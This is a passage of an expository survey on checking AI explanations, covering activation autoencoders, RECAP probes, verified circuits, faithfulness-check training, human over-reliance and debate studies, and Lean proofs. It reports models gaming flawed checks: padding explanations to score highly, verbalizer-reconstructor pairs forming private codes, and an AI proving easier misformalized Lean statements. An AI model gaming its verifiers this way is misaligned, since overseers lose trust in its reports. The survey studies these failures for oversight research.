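Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its answer matches the solver's. This is weaker than the usual sense of faithfulness, because the translation need not describe how the solver reached that answer. Kirchner and colleagues treat legibility and explanations of a model's reasoning as separate goals, either of which a developer can achieve without the other.

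A person needs an explanation of the model's internal features to predict how it will behave in other situations, but they cannot check that explanation by reading the output.

### Describing activations in words

At each point in a text, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called an *activation*, which encodes internal features. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural-language autoencoders, which describe these activations in words. One model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into a description. A second, the *reconstructor*, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions that closely resemble the original activation.

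In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measures the quality of a reconstruction ĥ of an activation h as

(cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and the floor is its average value when the reconstruction and the activation come from different texts. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The score requires no human judgments, so it is easy to compute for every description. But a high score shows only that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The reconstructor may ignore a false statement, in which case the statement does not lower the score.

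Dingeto tested a published verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, by changing one specific claim at a time. In a description of a text about a flood in Kansas, for example, the test might replace Kansas with Ohio. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the score when changed. The score stayed high when the descriptions were reworded but fell sharply when the content words were removed. It therefore reflected the general subject of the text and was little evidence of whether the details were true.

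The 2% figure is probably too low, because reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Separate tests also recovered specific facts from the activation only about a third as accurately as the general subject, so much of the detail may have been missing from it.

A description can also pass because the two models have developed a private code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the lamp is green" whenever the lamp is red, and the reconstructor learns to treat "green" as red. The reconstruction is good, but the description misleads anyone who reads it. Dingeto looked for such codes in small models trained on templated stories and market scenes, where the true content was known exactly, and found them in all five standard runs. One code used a detail that the model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained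 it.

A reconstructor trained separately from the pair can expose these codes. When Dingeto used one, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction did not solve the problem. The verbalizer raised its reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, but its results on the test of individual claims did not improve.

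### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto proposes to change the model under study instead of the one that describes it. The method, RECAP, starts with the developer choosing some content that should always be readable, such as whether certain words have appeared recently. During training, simple formulas try to predict this content from an activation by weighting and adding its numbers. The model learns to predict text and to make these formulas accurate at the same time, by minimising

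L(text) + w × L(content)

where each L measures prediction error and w sets the importance of the content. After training, the developer fits a new formula, called a *probe*, to check that the content really is readable. The original formulas cannot serve as the test, because they learned together with the model and may have adapted to it.

One experiment shows why the independent probe is necessary. It used 512 chosen words, most of which are absent from any given passage, so the original formulas achieved a low error by always predicting "absent", but a new probe showed that nothing had become readable. The method worked once training weighted present and absent words equally.

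Dingeto tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small language model. With 64 chosen words, a new probe ranked a present word above an absent one 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% without RECAP. Any loss in the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but there was a clear loss with 512.

The written descriptions improved less. Only 6% of the words the verbalizer named were in the text without RECAP, and 44% with it, so most of its claims were still false. But a person could now check them with the probe, which ranked true claims above false ones about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

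The probe also resisted an attack on the descriptions. An adversary replaced a true word with a false one, chosen so that the reconstruction score barely fell. With RECAP, the probe still distinguished true words from false ones 95% of the time, compared with no better than chance without it. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the list of chosen content. The adversary was also limited to editing the description, so an attack on the activation itself might succeed.

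RECAP certifies that a model stores certain information, but not that the model uses it. If a probe confirms that a bank's model stores an applicant's postcode, the bank still doesn't know whether the postcode influenced the loan decision. In Dingeto's experiments, replacing the activation that held the chosen content hardly changed the model's behaviour. A model could also carry out the important computation somewhere the probe doesn't measure. A description that passes the probe may therefore still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what the model actually computed.

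A developer cannot add the method to a finished model without further training, and the content becomes unreadable within a few hundred steps of later training unless the developer maintains it.

### Circuits that software can check

To explain what a model uses, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is enough to carry out a task. They usually support their account with examples and by switching parts off. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) turns such accounts into precise claims for a logic solver, a program that either proves a claim for all the cases covered or finds a counterexample. There are four claims:

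- The circuit makes the same choice as a short, readable program on every input in a stated list.
- Each connection in the circuit is needed for at least one of these inputs.
- Changes that should not matter to the task leave the choice unchanged.
- Small disturbances to the numbers at the end of the circuit never change the choice.

The fourth claim covers infinitely many possible disturbances, so no one could establish it by trying them all. But if the circuit chooses between two symbols by comparing weighted sums of its final numbers, a simple formula gives the largest disturbance it can withstand:

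radius = (lead of the chosen symbol) / (sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights)

The choice is safe as long as no number changes by as much as this radius.

Somani verified all four claims for a tiny model with about 8,000 parameters, which had to close a quotation or a bracket with the matching mark. The approach failed at the scale of GPT-2, an early language model. One bracket circuit was right on every prompt used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The search eventually found a circuit that got all 512 prompts in another new set right, but it kept all 144 of the network's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, so it did little to narrow down where the task happens.

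Somani then rebuilt the larger model to make it easier to verify, removing its normalization steps, which rescale numbers in a way that is hard to encode for the solver, and replacing two attention heads with short programs. Further training adjusted only the weights in these programs. The resulting circuit for quotation marks has three connections and satisfies all four claims on 1,280 prompts. Its smallest radius is about 0.015. The whole check took 67 seconds.

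These proofs apply to a rebuilt model choosing between two symbols on a fixed list of prompts. They don't show that the original model works the same way, and the circuit is known to fail on at least one input outside the list. Even the rebuilt model doesn't depend entirely on the verified mechanism. With both programs switched off, it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because the original network already had another way to do the task.

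### Programs that fit the examples but miss the rule

An exact check can still test the wrong thing. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues studied this in *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), using a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to new inputs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash either drew the new output directly or wrote a program to compute it. A program counted as an explanation if it reproduced every example, which anyone can confirm by running it.

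Requiring a program lowered the number of puzzles solved from 93 of 120 to 68 with the best program-writing method, a loss much like the legibility tax. The direct answers had a slightly larger budget, but a lack of attempts explains little of the gap. For 106 puzzles, the researchers obtained at least one program that fitted every example, so on at least 38 puzzles a verified explanation did not lead to the right answer.

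The examples in a puzzle usually fit more than one rule. Suppose every example contains only red shapes, which move two squares to the right. A program that moves all shapes and one that moves only red shapes would both reproduce the examples. If the new grid contains a blue shape, at most one of them is right. A person can confirm that a program fits the examples, but that check can't establish that the program follows the intended rule.

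Checking programs against the examples therefore rarely rejects a correct program, but it accepts many wrong ones. In each batch of 120 puzzles, at most two were solved by a program that failed on an example. Choosing better among the accepted programs would help only a little. When the model wrote 16 programs per puzzle, at least one was correct on 71 or 72 puzzles, and the method submitted a correct one on 61 to 64. On about 30 other puzzles, some program fitted the examples but none gave the right answer.

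Programs did have some benefits. The search could stop once it had two fitting programs that gave different answers to the new grid, which saved up to 38% of the model calls with almost no loss in puzzles solved when the model simply sampled programs. Stopping at the first fitting program saved 73% of the calls but solved about ten fewer puzzles. Methods that wrote programs also solved seven puzzles that no other method solved. But the disadvantage of writing programs may not shrink as models improve. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, direct answers solved over 30 more puzzles than programs did at every budget. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues did not try letting the model answer first and then write a program to explain its answer, which would resemble Kim and Lee's separation of solver and translator.

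### Training against a flawed check

A flawed check does more damage when a developer trains a model to pass it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this using rules that allow or block the actions of AI agents. Each decision depends on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could compute exactly which facts were enough to determine each decision. A model had to explain the decisions, and an explanation counted as faithful if it cited the facts that mattered. Faithfulness here refers to the rules behind the decision, not the model's own computation.

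Their exact score combines precision P, the share of cited facts that matter, with recall R, the share of the necessary facts that the explanation cites:

2PR / (P + R)

Suppose three facts determine a decision and an explanation cites eight, including those three. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is about 0.55. It would get a perfect score on a test that measures only whether the cited facts are enough to determine the decision.

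Before any training, the researchers compared several imperfect checks with the exact score. They gave each check pairs of explanations and counted how often it scored the worse one higher, treating a tie as half an error. A check that looked only at whether the stated decision was right had an error rate of 50.4%, about chance, because it gives the same score to a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one when both state the right decision. The check for sufficient facts had an error rate of 21%.

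They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each check. It started with an exact score of 0.731 on new rules. Training on the exact score raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Training on the check for sufficient facts lowered it to 0.667 and 0.639, because the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. In the first of these runs, the model scored 0.940 on the flawed check.

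The check based only on decisions soon gave every explanation full marks. The training method relies on differences between scores, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The exact score ended at 0.714, close to where it began.

When a language model judged which facts each explanation cited, the exact score rose to 0.865, about as high as with the exact check, even though the judge made some errors. But the researchers' exact calculation determined which facts mattered, so this result gives little reason to trust a language model to judge whole explanations by itself.

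Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment in ten more runs with different models and settings. The check for sufficient facts lowered the exact score relative to exact training in all ten runs, and clearly in seven. The loss was at most 0.096, less than half the original average of 0.218. None of their explanations for the difference held up. They tested no model with more than 4 billion parameters.

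The model also padded its explanations on real access rules that it had not seen in training. Citing almost every fact gave these explanations a recall of 0.965 and therefore the highest combined score of all the models tested, though not by a significant margin. Their low precision revealed the padding, which a developer who compared only the combined scores would have missed.

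## What experiments with people show

A single accuracy score can mislead when people check AI answers. People who accept every answer are as accurate as the AI but catch none of its mistakes. An experiment can reveal this only if it includes wrong AI answers and the researchers report separately how people judged them.

### Telling better checking from agreement

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from their general readiness to reject. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply it to people who work with an automated checker. In the theory, each output gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it is. The impressions from correct outputs form a bell curve, and those from faulty outputs form the same curve shifted upwards. The reviewer rejects any output whose impression exceeds a threshold.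 Their *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs. If their d′ is 1.645, they catch half of the faulty ones. If a checker raises their d′ to 2.993, they catch 91% and their false rejection rate stays at 5%. To catch 91% without the checker, they would have to lower their threshold for rejection until they also rejected 38% of the correct outputs.

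A high H corresponds to soundness and a low F to completeness. An aid that improves checking raises d′, but one that only makes people more trusting may leave it unchanged, because they reject fewer faulty outputs as well as fewer correct ones.

### How long it takes to follow an explanation

Early experiments measured how easily people could follow an explanation, not whether it helped them catch an AI's mistakes. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people online for six experiments about imaginary aliens. In three experiments, participants read rules about what an alien likes to eat in different circumstances, a description of the current circumstances and a recommended meal. In the other three, the rules matched symptoms with medicines. Participants had to say whether the recommendation followed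 from the rules, which it did half the time.

Participants took three to four seconds longer for each extra line of rules, so a list of ten lines took them almost half a minute longer than a list of two. Each new concept, such as "windy" for times when the alien is coughing or checking the news, added about eight seconds in the food experiment and five in the medicine one. Participants were 15 and 12 seconds faster, respectively, when the rules spelled the idea out wherever it came up, although the researchers had expected definitions to save time. Repeating a condition in several rules added only about two seconds per repetition.

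These changes had little effect on accuracy. The instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed, and the researchers excluded about a quarter of them, nearly all for failing practice questions. The results therefore show that, for people willing and able to do the task, complexity mostly increased the time they took. So decomposing an explanation into more named parts can use up the time available for checking, even if each part is simple.

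The experiments tested only the step from the explanation to the output. Participants took the rules as given, so they would have approved a recommendation that followed from the rules even if the rules were false.

### Finding the wrong step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students at two American universities to find errors in the explanations themselves, which were worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions, one correct and nine that each had a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong unit or a missing step. They had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

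The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats that showed the same reasoning: plain text, highlighted text that students could step through, lines of simple code, or a diagram with arrows connecting the quantities.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
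| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats led to significantly more correct verdicts than plain text, with effect sizes of 0.32, 0.38 and 0.51. The last figure means that a randomly chosen student from the diagram group would outscore a randomly chosen student from the plain-text group about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another, and none was significantly faster than plain text. The paper reports the same value of the test statistic for overall differences in verdicts, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

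Each student saw only one correct solution, so a student who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often students wrongly rejected correct work. A format that only made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores. The results for error location are evidence against suspicion as the explanation, because a suspicious student still has to find the right step, and the diagram's advantage was even larger on that task.

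The study measures how much the layout of an explanation matters. Nobody judged answers without an explanation. The students could presumably have solved these problems themselves, since the problems were for children and the students were all taking or had taken university courses. The diagram probably helped them check more carefully, but it did not let them check a kind of output they couldn't check before.

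### When the AI's verdict is wrong

Jain and colleagues used a harder task and recorded what happened when the AI was wrong. They paid untrained people to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already established the right answers. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned about them. It was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while participants working alone were right on 75.1%. Jain and colleagues then focused on the 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker was least confident, where it was right on only 60.5%.

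The study compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help from the AI but could search the web. The other nine also saw various parts of the AI's work. The table shows three of the groups. The two figures marked with an asterisk and the values of d′ are calculated from the study's other percentages. These calculations count participants who disagreed with the AI's verdict as rejecting it.

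| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | 45%* | 69.8% | 0.95* |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. This pattern would be expected if people had simply become more inclined to agree. Jain and colleagues use the term *over-reliance* for cases where an AI's help makes people less accurate when the AI is wrong. People who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

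The net effect of agreeing with the AI depends on how often the AI is right. On these 280 sentences, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the two effects had stayed the same size, overall accuracy would have risen by about 12 points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would then have concluded that the explanations were a great success.

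Over-reliance was hard to prevent. The researchers warned participants in several places that the AI could be misleading, and in another experiment they offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80% accuracy. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong. People given any of the kinds of help also spent longer on each sentence than those without it.

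The evidence of over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% has a p-value of 0.023, so a difference this large would appear about 2% of the time if quotations had no effect. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If those comparisons were independent and no kind of help had an effect, at least one would have a p-value this low almost a fifth of the time.

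Jain and colleagues also combined people and the AI by letting the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and taking a majority vote among people on the other 280. The combined verdicts were right on 89.3% of all sentences when people worked unaided and 91.3% when they had quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The final verdicts improved, but no person checked the 85% of sentences that the AI decided. Some of the people who had quotations had also practised in earlier experiments, which may account for part of the two-point difference.

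### One adviser or two opponents

If a single AI's argument mainly produces agreement, adding a second AI that argues for the opposite answer might make people compare the two arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on disputed claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. From a pool of 650 people, they chose 68 participants, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged a claim, spent three rounds either questioning two AI debaters or consulting a single AI adviser, and then judged the claim again. The adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. All the AI systems had access to relevant sources and cited them.

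Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultations with an adviser. In the consultations, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser was wrong, so participants moved towards the adviser's answer by almost the same amount in both cases. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell whether the adviser's position was right, rose only from about 0.6 to 0.7, as calculated from these figures. About half of the participants who were right at first gave up the right answer when the adviser argued against it.

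The two debaters disagreed, so participants could not have gained from debate by agreeing with whatever the AI said. Participants with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultations with a single adviser. They were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultation, but about half of that gap arose because consultations made them less accurate. For sceptical participants, the gap was about five points and not statistically significant.

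Participants were also somewhat more realistic about their own accuracy after a debate than after a consultation. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultations, where lower is better. Someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25, so participants' stated confidence after a debate was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

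### Debate on unfamiliar subjects

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, unlike COVID-19, about which many people already had opinions. One subject was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. The researchers assigned 507 people to five arrangements, and about half of each group held a false general belief about the subject. In the basic arrangement, each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

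Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. In a comparison group that consulted a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's percentages are consistent with 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after. If everyone had guessed at random after reading the debate, about 46 would have been right, so people giving up false beliefs and guessing could account for about half of the improvement. In a group this size, 53 is also too close to 46 to rule out that everyone was guessing.

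After reading a debate, people were right more often when they felt sure. Across the basic arrangement and the group discussions, 61.3% of all judgments were right. People reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 for 27.6% of the judgments, and 75% of those were right. A developer could therefore use only the confident judgments, but most outputs would then go unchecked. Combining several people's judgments in a vote weighted by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy, the best result in the study. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

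The comparison with AI judges is less straightforward than the title suggests. When not told what to believe, most of the commercial models were right about 85% to 93% of the time before they read the debate, so they had few mistakes to correct. After reading it, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, reading a debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. People with false beliefs were evidently more willing to change their minds, but a model told to believe something may not be a good substitute for a person who believes it.

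Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges at least as accurate as people. After debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human participants. When it played a person with a given background and the debaters knew that background, it was right 78.5% of the time. The two studies used different models, subjects and instructions, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

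Jain and colleagues also tested a form of debate, in which participants saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than the 67.3% of people without help. The researchers suggest that the two arguments were too long to read carefully, and they had not trained the model to argue both sides. Their comparison was also more demanding, because the people without help could search the web, whereas the other two debate experiments compared people's final answers with their quick initial guesses. Some of the gain in those experiments may therefore come from spending several more minutes on a question with relevant information, which a search engine might also have provided.

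### Testing the same people with and without help

A better experiment would have each person judge one set of outputs unaided and another with explanations, with the same amount of time for each. Half the people would start with the explanations, so that practice and tiredness affected both conditions equally. Both sets would have to contain correct and faulty outputs of similar difficulty, including faulty ones for which the AI gives a convincing explanation. If d′ is higher with the explanations, the explanations have improved people's checking, however much people trust the AI.

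A final unaided test on new outputs would show whether the explanations had also taught people something. If d′ stays above its original level, C has grown. If it returns to that level, the explanations worked only as certificates. If it falls below, people may have come to depend on the explanations. The test needs a comparison group that practises for the same time without explanations, which the study of chess grandmasters lacked.

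Such an experiment needs many judgments. If a person catches 80% of 50 faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 20% of 50 correct ones, their estimated d′ is about 1.7, with a standard error of about 0.3. The difference between the person's d′ in two such conditions has a standard error of about 0.4. In the fact-checking study, the quotations seem to have raised d′ from 0.85 to 1.18, and researchers would have to average over dozens of people to detect an improvement of that size.

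Even a clear rise in d′ would not prove that the set V of checkable outputs had grown. An output belongs to V only if the verifier can judge it reliably, and even with the best help, people were wrong about more than a quarter of the difficult sentences and nearly a third of the COVID-19 claims. Their average might have risen because a few outputs became easy to check or because all of them became slightly less difficult. To find out, researchers could have many people judge each output with and without the explanation, then count the outputs that at least 95% of people judge correctly with the explanation but fewer than 95% judge correctly without it. Only these outputs would show that V had grown.

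The fact-checking study and the prover-verifier game both fit Fok and Weld's view that people benefit from explanations that let them verify an answer. But neither shows how many claims participants verified, because the researchers recorded participants' final verdicts and not their checks.

### What happens when people lose practice

People's unaided ability can change during an experiment and long after it. When Jain and colleagues invited the same pool of people back, their unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer helped them, and seeing everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. The benefit of an aid depends on what people can already do, so a developer who tests it once on beginners may keep using it after it has started to make people less accurate.

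These people had kept practising. Gan and Gan consider what happens when a good automated checker removes the need to practise. In their model, the person and the checker both contribute evidence about whether an output is faulty. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the squares of their sensitivities add up:

d′(together)² = d′(person)² + d′(checker)²

For the reviewer described earlier, adding a checker with a d′ of 2.5 would raise the combined value from 1.645 to 2.993. The table shows what happens if the reviewer's own skill then declines, assuming they still wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs.

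| Reviewer's own d′ | Errors caught alone | Errors caught with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 26% | 85% |
| 0 | 5% | 80% |

If an employer tests the reviewer only with the checker switched on, a complete loss of skill looks like a modest drop in errors caught, from 91% to 80%. The employer might also choose not to maintain the skill, because raising the reviewer's own d′ from 0 to 1.645 catches only another 11% of errors when the checker is on, compared with another 45% when it is off.

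Gan and Gan model organizations that weigh the cost of practice against the cost of missed errors. In their example, an organization with a weak checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. One with an excellent checker catches 99.3% while it works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organization has stopped routine practice. The second organization starts retraining at once and is within six percentage points of the first after ten periods. It could also have its reviewers accept a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%. They would then catch 50.6% of errors immediately but reject four times as many correct outputs.

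A plan to retrain people after a failure does not protect the organization until the training takes effect. Suppose that takes four periods and people lose 10% of their skill each period. They would need to start with 1.372 units of skill to have one unit left just before the training takes effect, after three losses of 10%. An organization can instead decide in advance what share of errors its people must always be able to catch unaided. In the example, requiring at least 50% does not raise total costs with the weaker checkers and raises them by about 15% with the best one.

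These figures come from a model, not from measurements of a real organization. The model also assumes that the checker can replace some of the person's skill, whereas some tools make expert judgment more valuable. The closest evidence from practice is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and others, which Gan and Gan discuss. After hospitals introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was observational, so differences in their patients or in how hard they looked could also explain the drop.

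Some industries already require practice. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, and a nuclear reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter. Gan and Gan point out that such rules are based on hours or repetitions, while safety depends on how many errors a person can still catch unaided.

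The model covers a checker that people know has failed. A checker that keeps running but gives wrong verdicts may be worse. In the fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's reasoning and wrong verdicts were correct about 45% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who had no help.

Loss of skill also affects explanations, because they have to end in claims the person can judge. If reviewers stop reading code because a tool reads it for them, they may eventually be unable to confirm that a counter falls by one each time a loop repeats, and then they could no longer verify an explanation that rests on this claim. C⁺ would shrink along with C, even though the AI's explanations had not changed.

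### Tasks that nobody can grade

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers, but people most need help with outputs whose correctness nobody can establish. The tasks also differed in how much people already knew or could find out. The students could have solved the mathematics problems, and the fact-checkers could look things up. Before getting help, people had 63% accuracy on the COVID-19 claims and were at about chance on the unfamiliar technologies, where accuracy with help was also lowest, at 57.6%. The studies differ too much to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect people to do well on questions further beyond their knowledge.

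Results from gradable tasks probably carry over best to ungradable ones when people do the same thing in both. Comparing a quotation with its source is no harder when the quotation supports an unproven theory than when it supports a well-known fact, so someone who does this reliably on gradable tasks can probably do it on ungradable ones. Deciding whether twenty accurate quotations justify the theory is a different skill, and doing well on a test of simple facts is little evidence of it. Researchers could measure people's accuracy on each kind of claim and step separately, then see which ones an explanation for an ungradable output requires.

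A team could also plant errors, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the team changes one step in a long AI-written argument, it knows that this step is wrong even if nobody knows whether the rest is right. The share of planted errors that reviewers find estimates H. This estimate may be too high, because a capable AI's own mistakes may be subtler than the ones people think of planting. F is harder to estimate, since an objection to an unchanged step may be a false alarm or may identify a real error. Without F, the team cannot calculate d′ or tell a careful reviewer from one who objects to everything.

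Letting the AI handle the cases where it is confident has the same problem. Jain and colleagues could do this because they had checked, on sentences with known answers, that the AI was usually right when it was confident. They also used the same sentences to choose the confidence level at which people took over and to report the results, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. They expect experts to find it increasingly hard to supply reliable answers for such tests, and suggest that for some questions, such as moral ones, there may be no good way to get them even now.

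## Checking new mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the field best suited to verifiable explanation. A proof is an explanation made of steps, and people can write it so precisely that a computer can check each step. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs for famous problems. No person had read these proofs in full, so mathematicians had to decide how much they could conclude from a computer's check.

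### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs written in a strict formal language. Most of the computer-checked AI proofs of 2026 are in Lean, which people use with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define a number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. They then state formally that for all m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even.

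The proof itself is an object, called a *proof term*, that a program can inspect. A proof that m is even consists of a number k and a proof that m = k + k. A proof that m + n is even whenever m and n are even is a procedure. It takes a proof that m is even, containing a number k, and a proof that n is even, containing a number l. It returns the number k + l and a proof that m + n = (k + l) + (k + l).

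A small program at the core of Lean, the *kernel*, then applies a fixed set of logical rules to check that the proof term proves the statement. People rarely write proof terms by hand. They or an AI write short commands, which Lean expands into a proof term. If the AI makes a mistake, or the part of Lean that expands the commands has a bug, the kernel should reject the result. A person therefore has to trust only the kernel, however the proof was produced. The kernel also avoids the small errors that human checkers make as they tire, which add up over a long proof.

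To accept a theorem with a Lean proof, a person needs to know that the kernel accepted the proof, that the proof assumes nothing improper, and that the formal statement matches what they meant. They may be able to judge these claims even if they cannot judge directly whether the theorem is true, and a longer proof does not give them more to check.

### What the kernel does not check

Every proof rests on *axioms*, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Mathlib uses three standard ones. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a file can add other axioms, which are then assumed instead of proved. An added axiom could even be the theorem the file is meant to prove.

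Lean also allows shortcuts. The word "sorry" marks a gap that the writer intends to fill later, and Lean accepts everything that depends on it. Another shortcut uses Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, for part of the check. Both are easy to find because a single command lists everything a theorem assumes.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind. The kernel guarantees only that the proof proves the statement in the file, so a mistranslated statement produces no error message. As noze points out, a person has to read the statement to check that it correctly translates the conjecture in the title.

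### A provable statement that is not the intended theorem

The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might formalize it by saying that for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4. In Lean, this is:

```
theorem close_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
  Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧
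  p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and ℕ stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A mathematician would probably find nothing wrong with the statement. Squaring makes the order of p and q irrelevant. Two different primes above 2 are both odd, so if they are at most 2 apart, they differ by exactly 2.

But ℕ contains no negative numbers, so Lean defines p − q as 0 whenever q is larger than p. For p = 101 and q = 211, Lean computes (p − q)² as 0, whereas ordinary arithmetic gives 12,100. This makes the statement easy to prove, because any prime p above N and any prime q above p satisfy it. Such primes always exist, since Euclid showed that there is no largest prime. The kernel would accept this proof, which needs no extra axioms and leaves no gaps, but the proof establishes nothing about twin primes.

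A person can catch the mistake without reading the proof. They could use Lean to check whether 101 and 211 satisfy the last condition, and would be surprised to find that they do. They could also try to derive a consequence of the intended theorem, such as the existence of a prime p above 1,000 for which p + 2 is also prime. Lean can prove this from an example, but not from the faulty theorem, which doesn't guarantee such a pair. The best fix is to avoid subtraction and state that for every N there is a prime p above N such that p + 2 is also prime.

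An AI that writes both the statement and the proof could exploit such gaps. If developers reward it whenever the kernel accepts a proof, they also reward it for proving easier statements than the ones people wanted.

### How people check a proof by reading it

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary prose and leave many routine steps to the reader. A journal editor sends a submitted proof to one or more specialists, called referees, who may spend months on it. They judge whether the result is correct, new and important, and often concentrate on the steps most likely to fail instead of confirming every line.

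How often referees miss errors is largely unknown, because journals do not plant mistakes in manuscripts and nobody rechecks most published proofs. In a 2013 study, Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Most of those who accepted the argument still accepted it after reading an objection that others had raised. These results give some reason for caution, but they do not give an error rate for referees, because some of the disagreement may have been about how much detail a proof needs.

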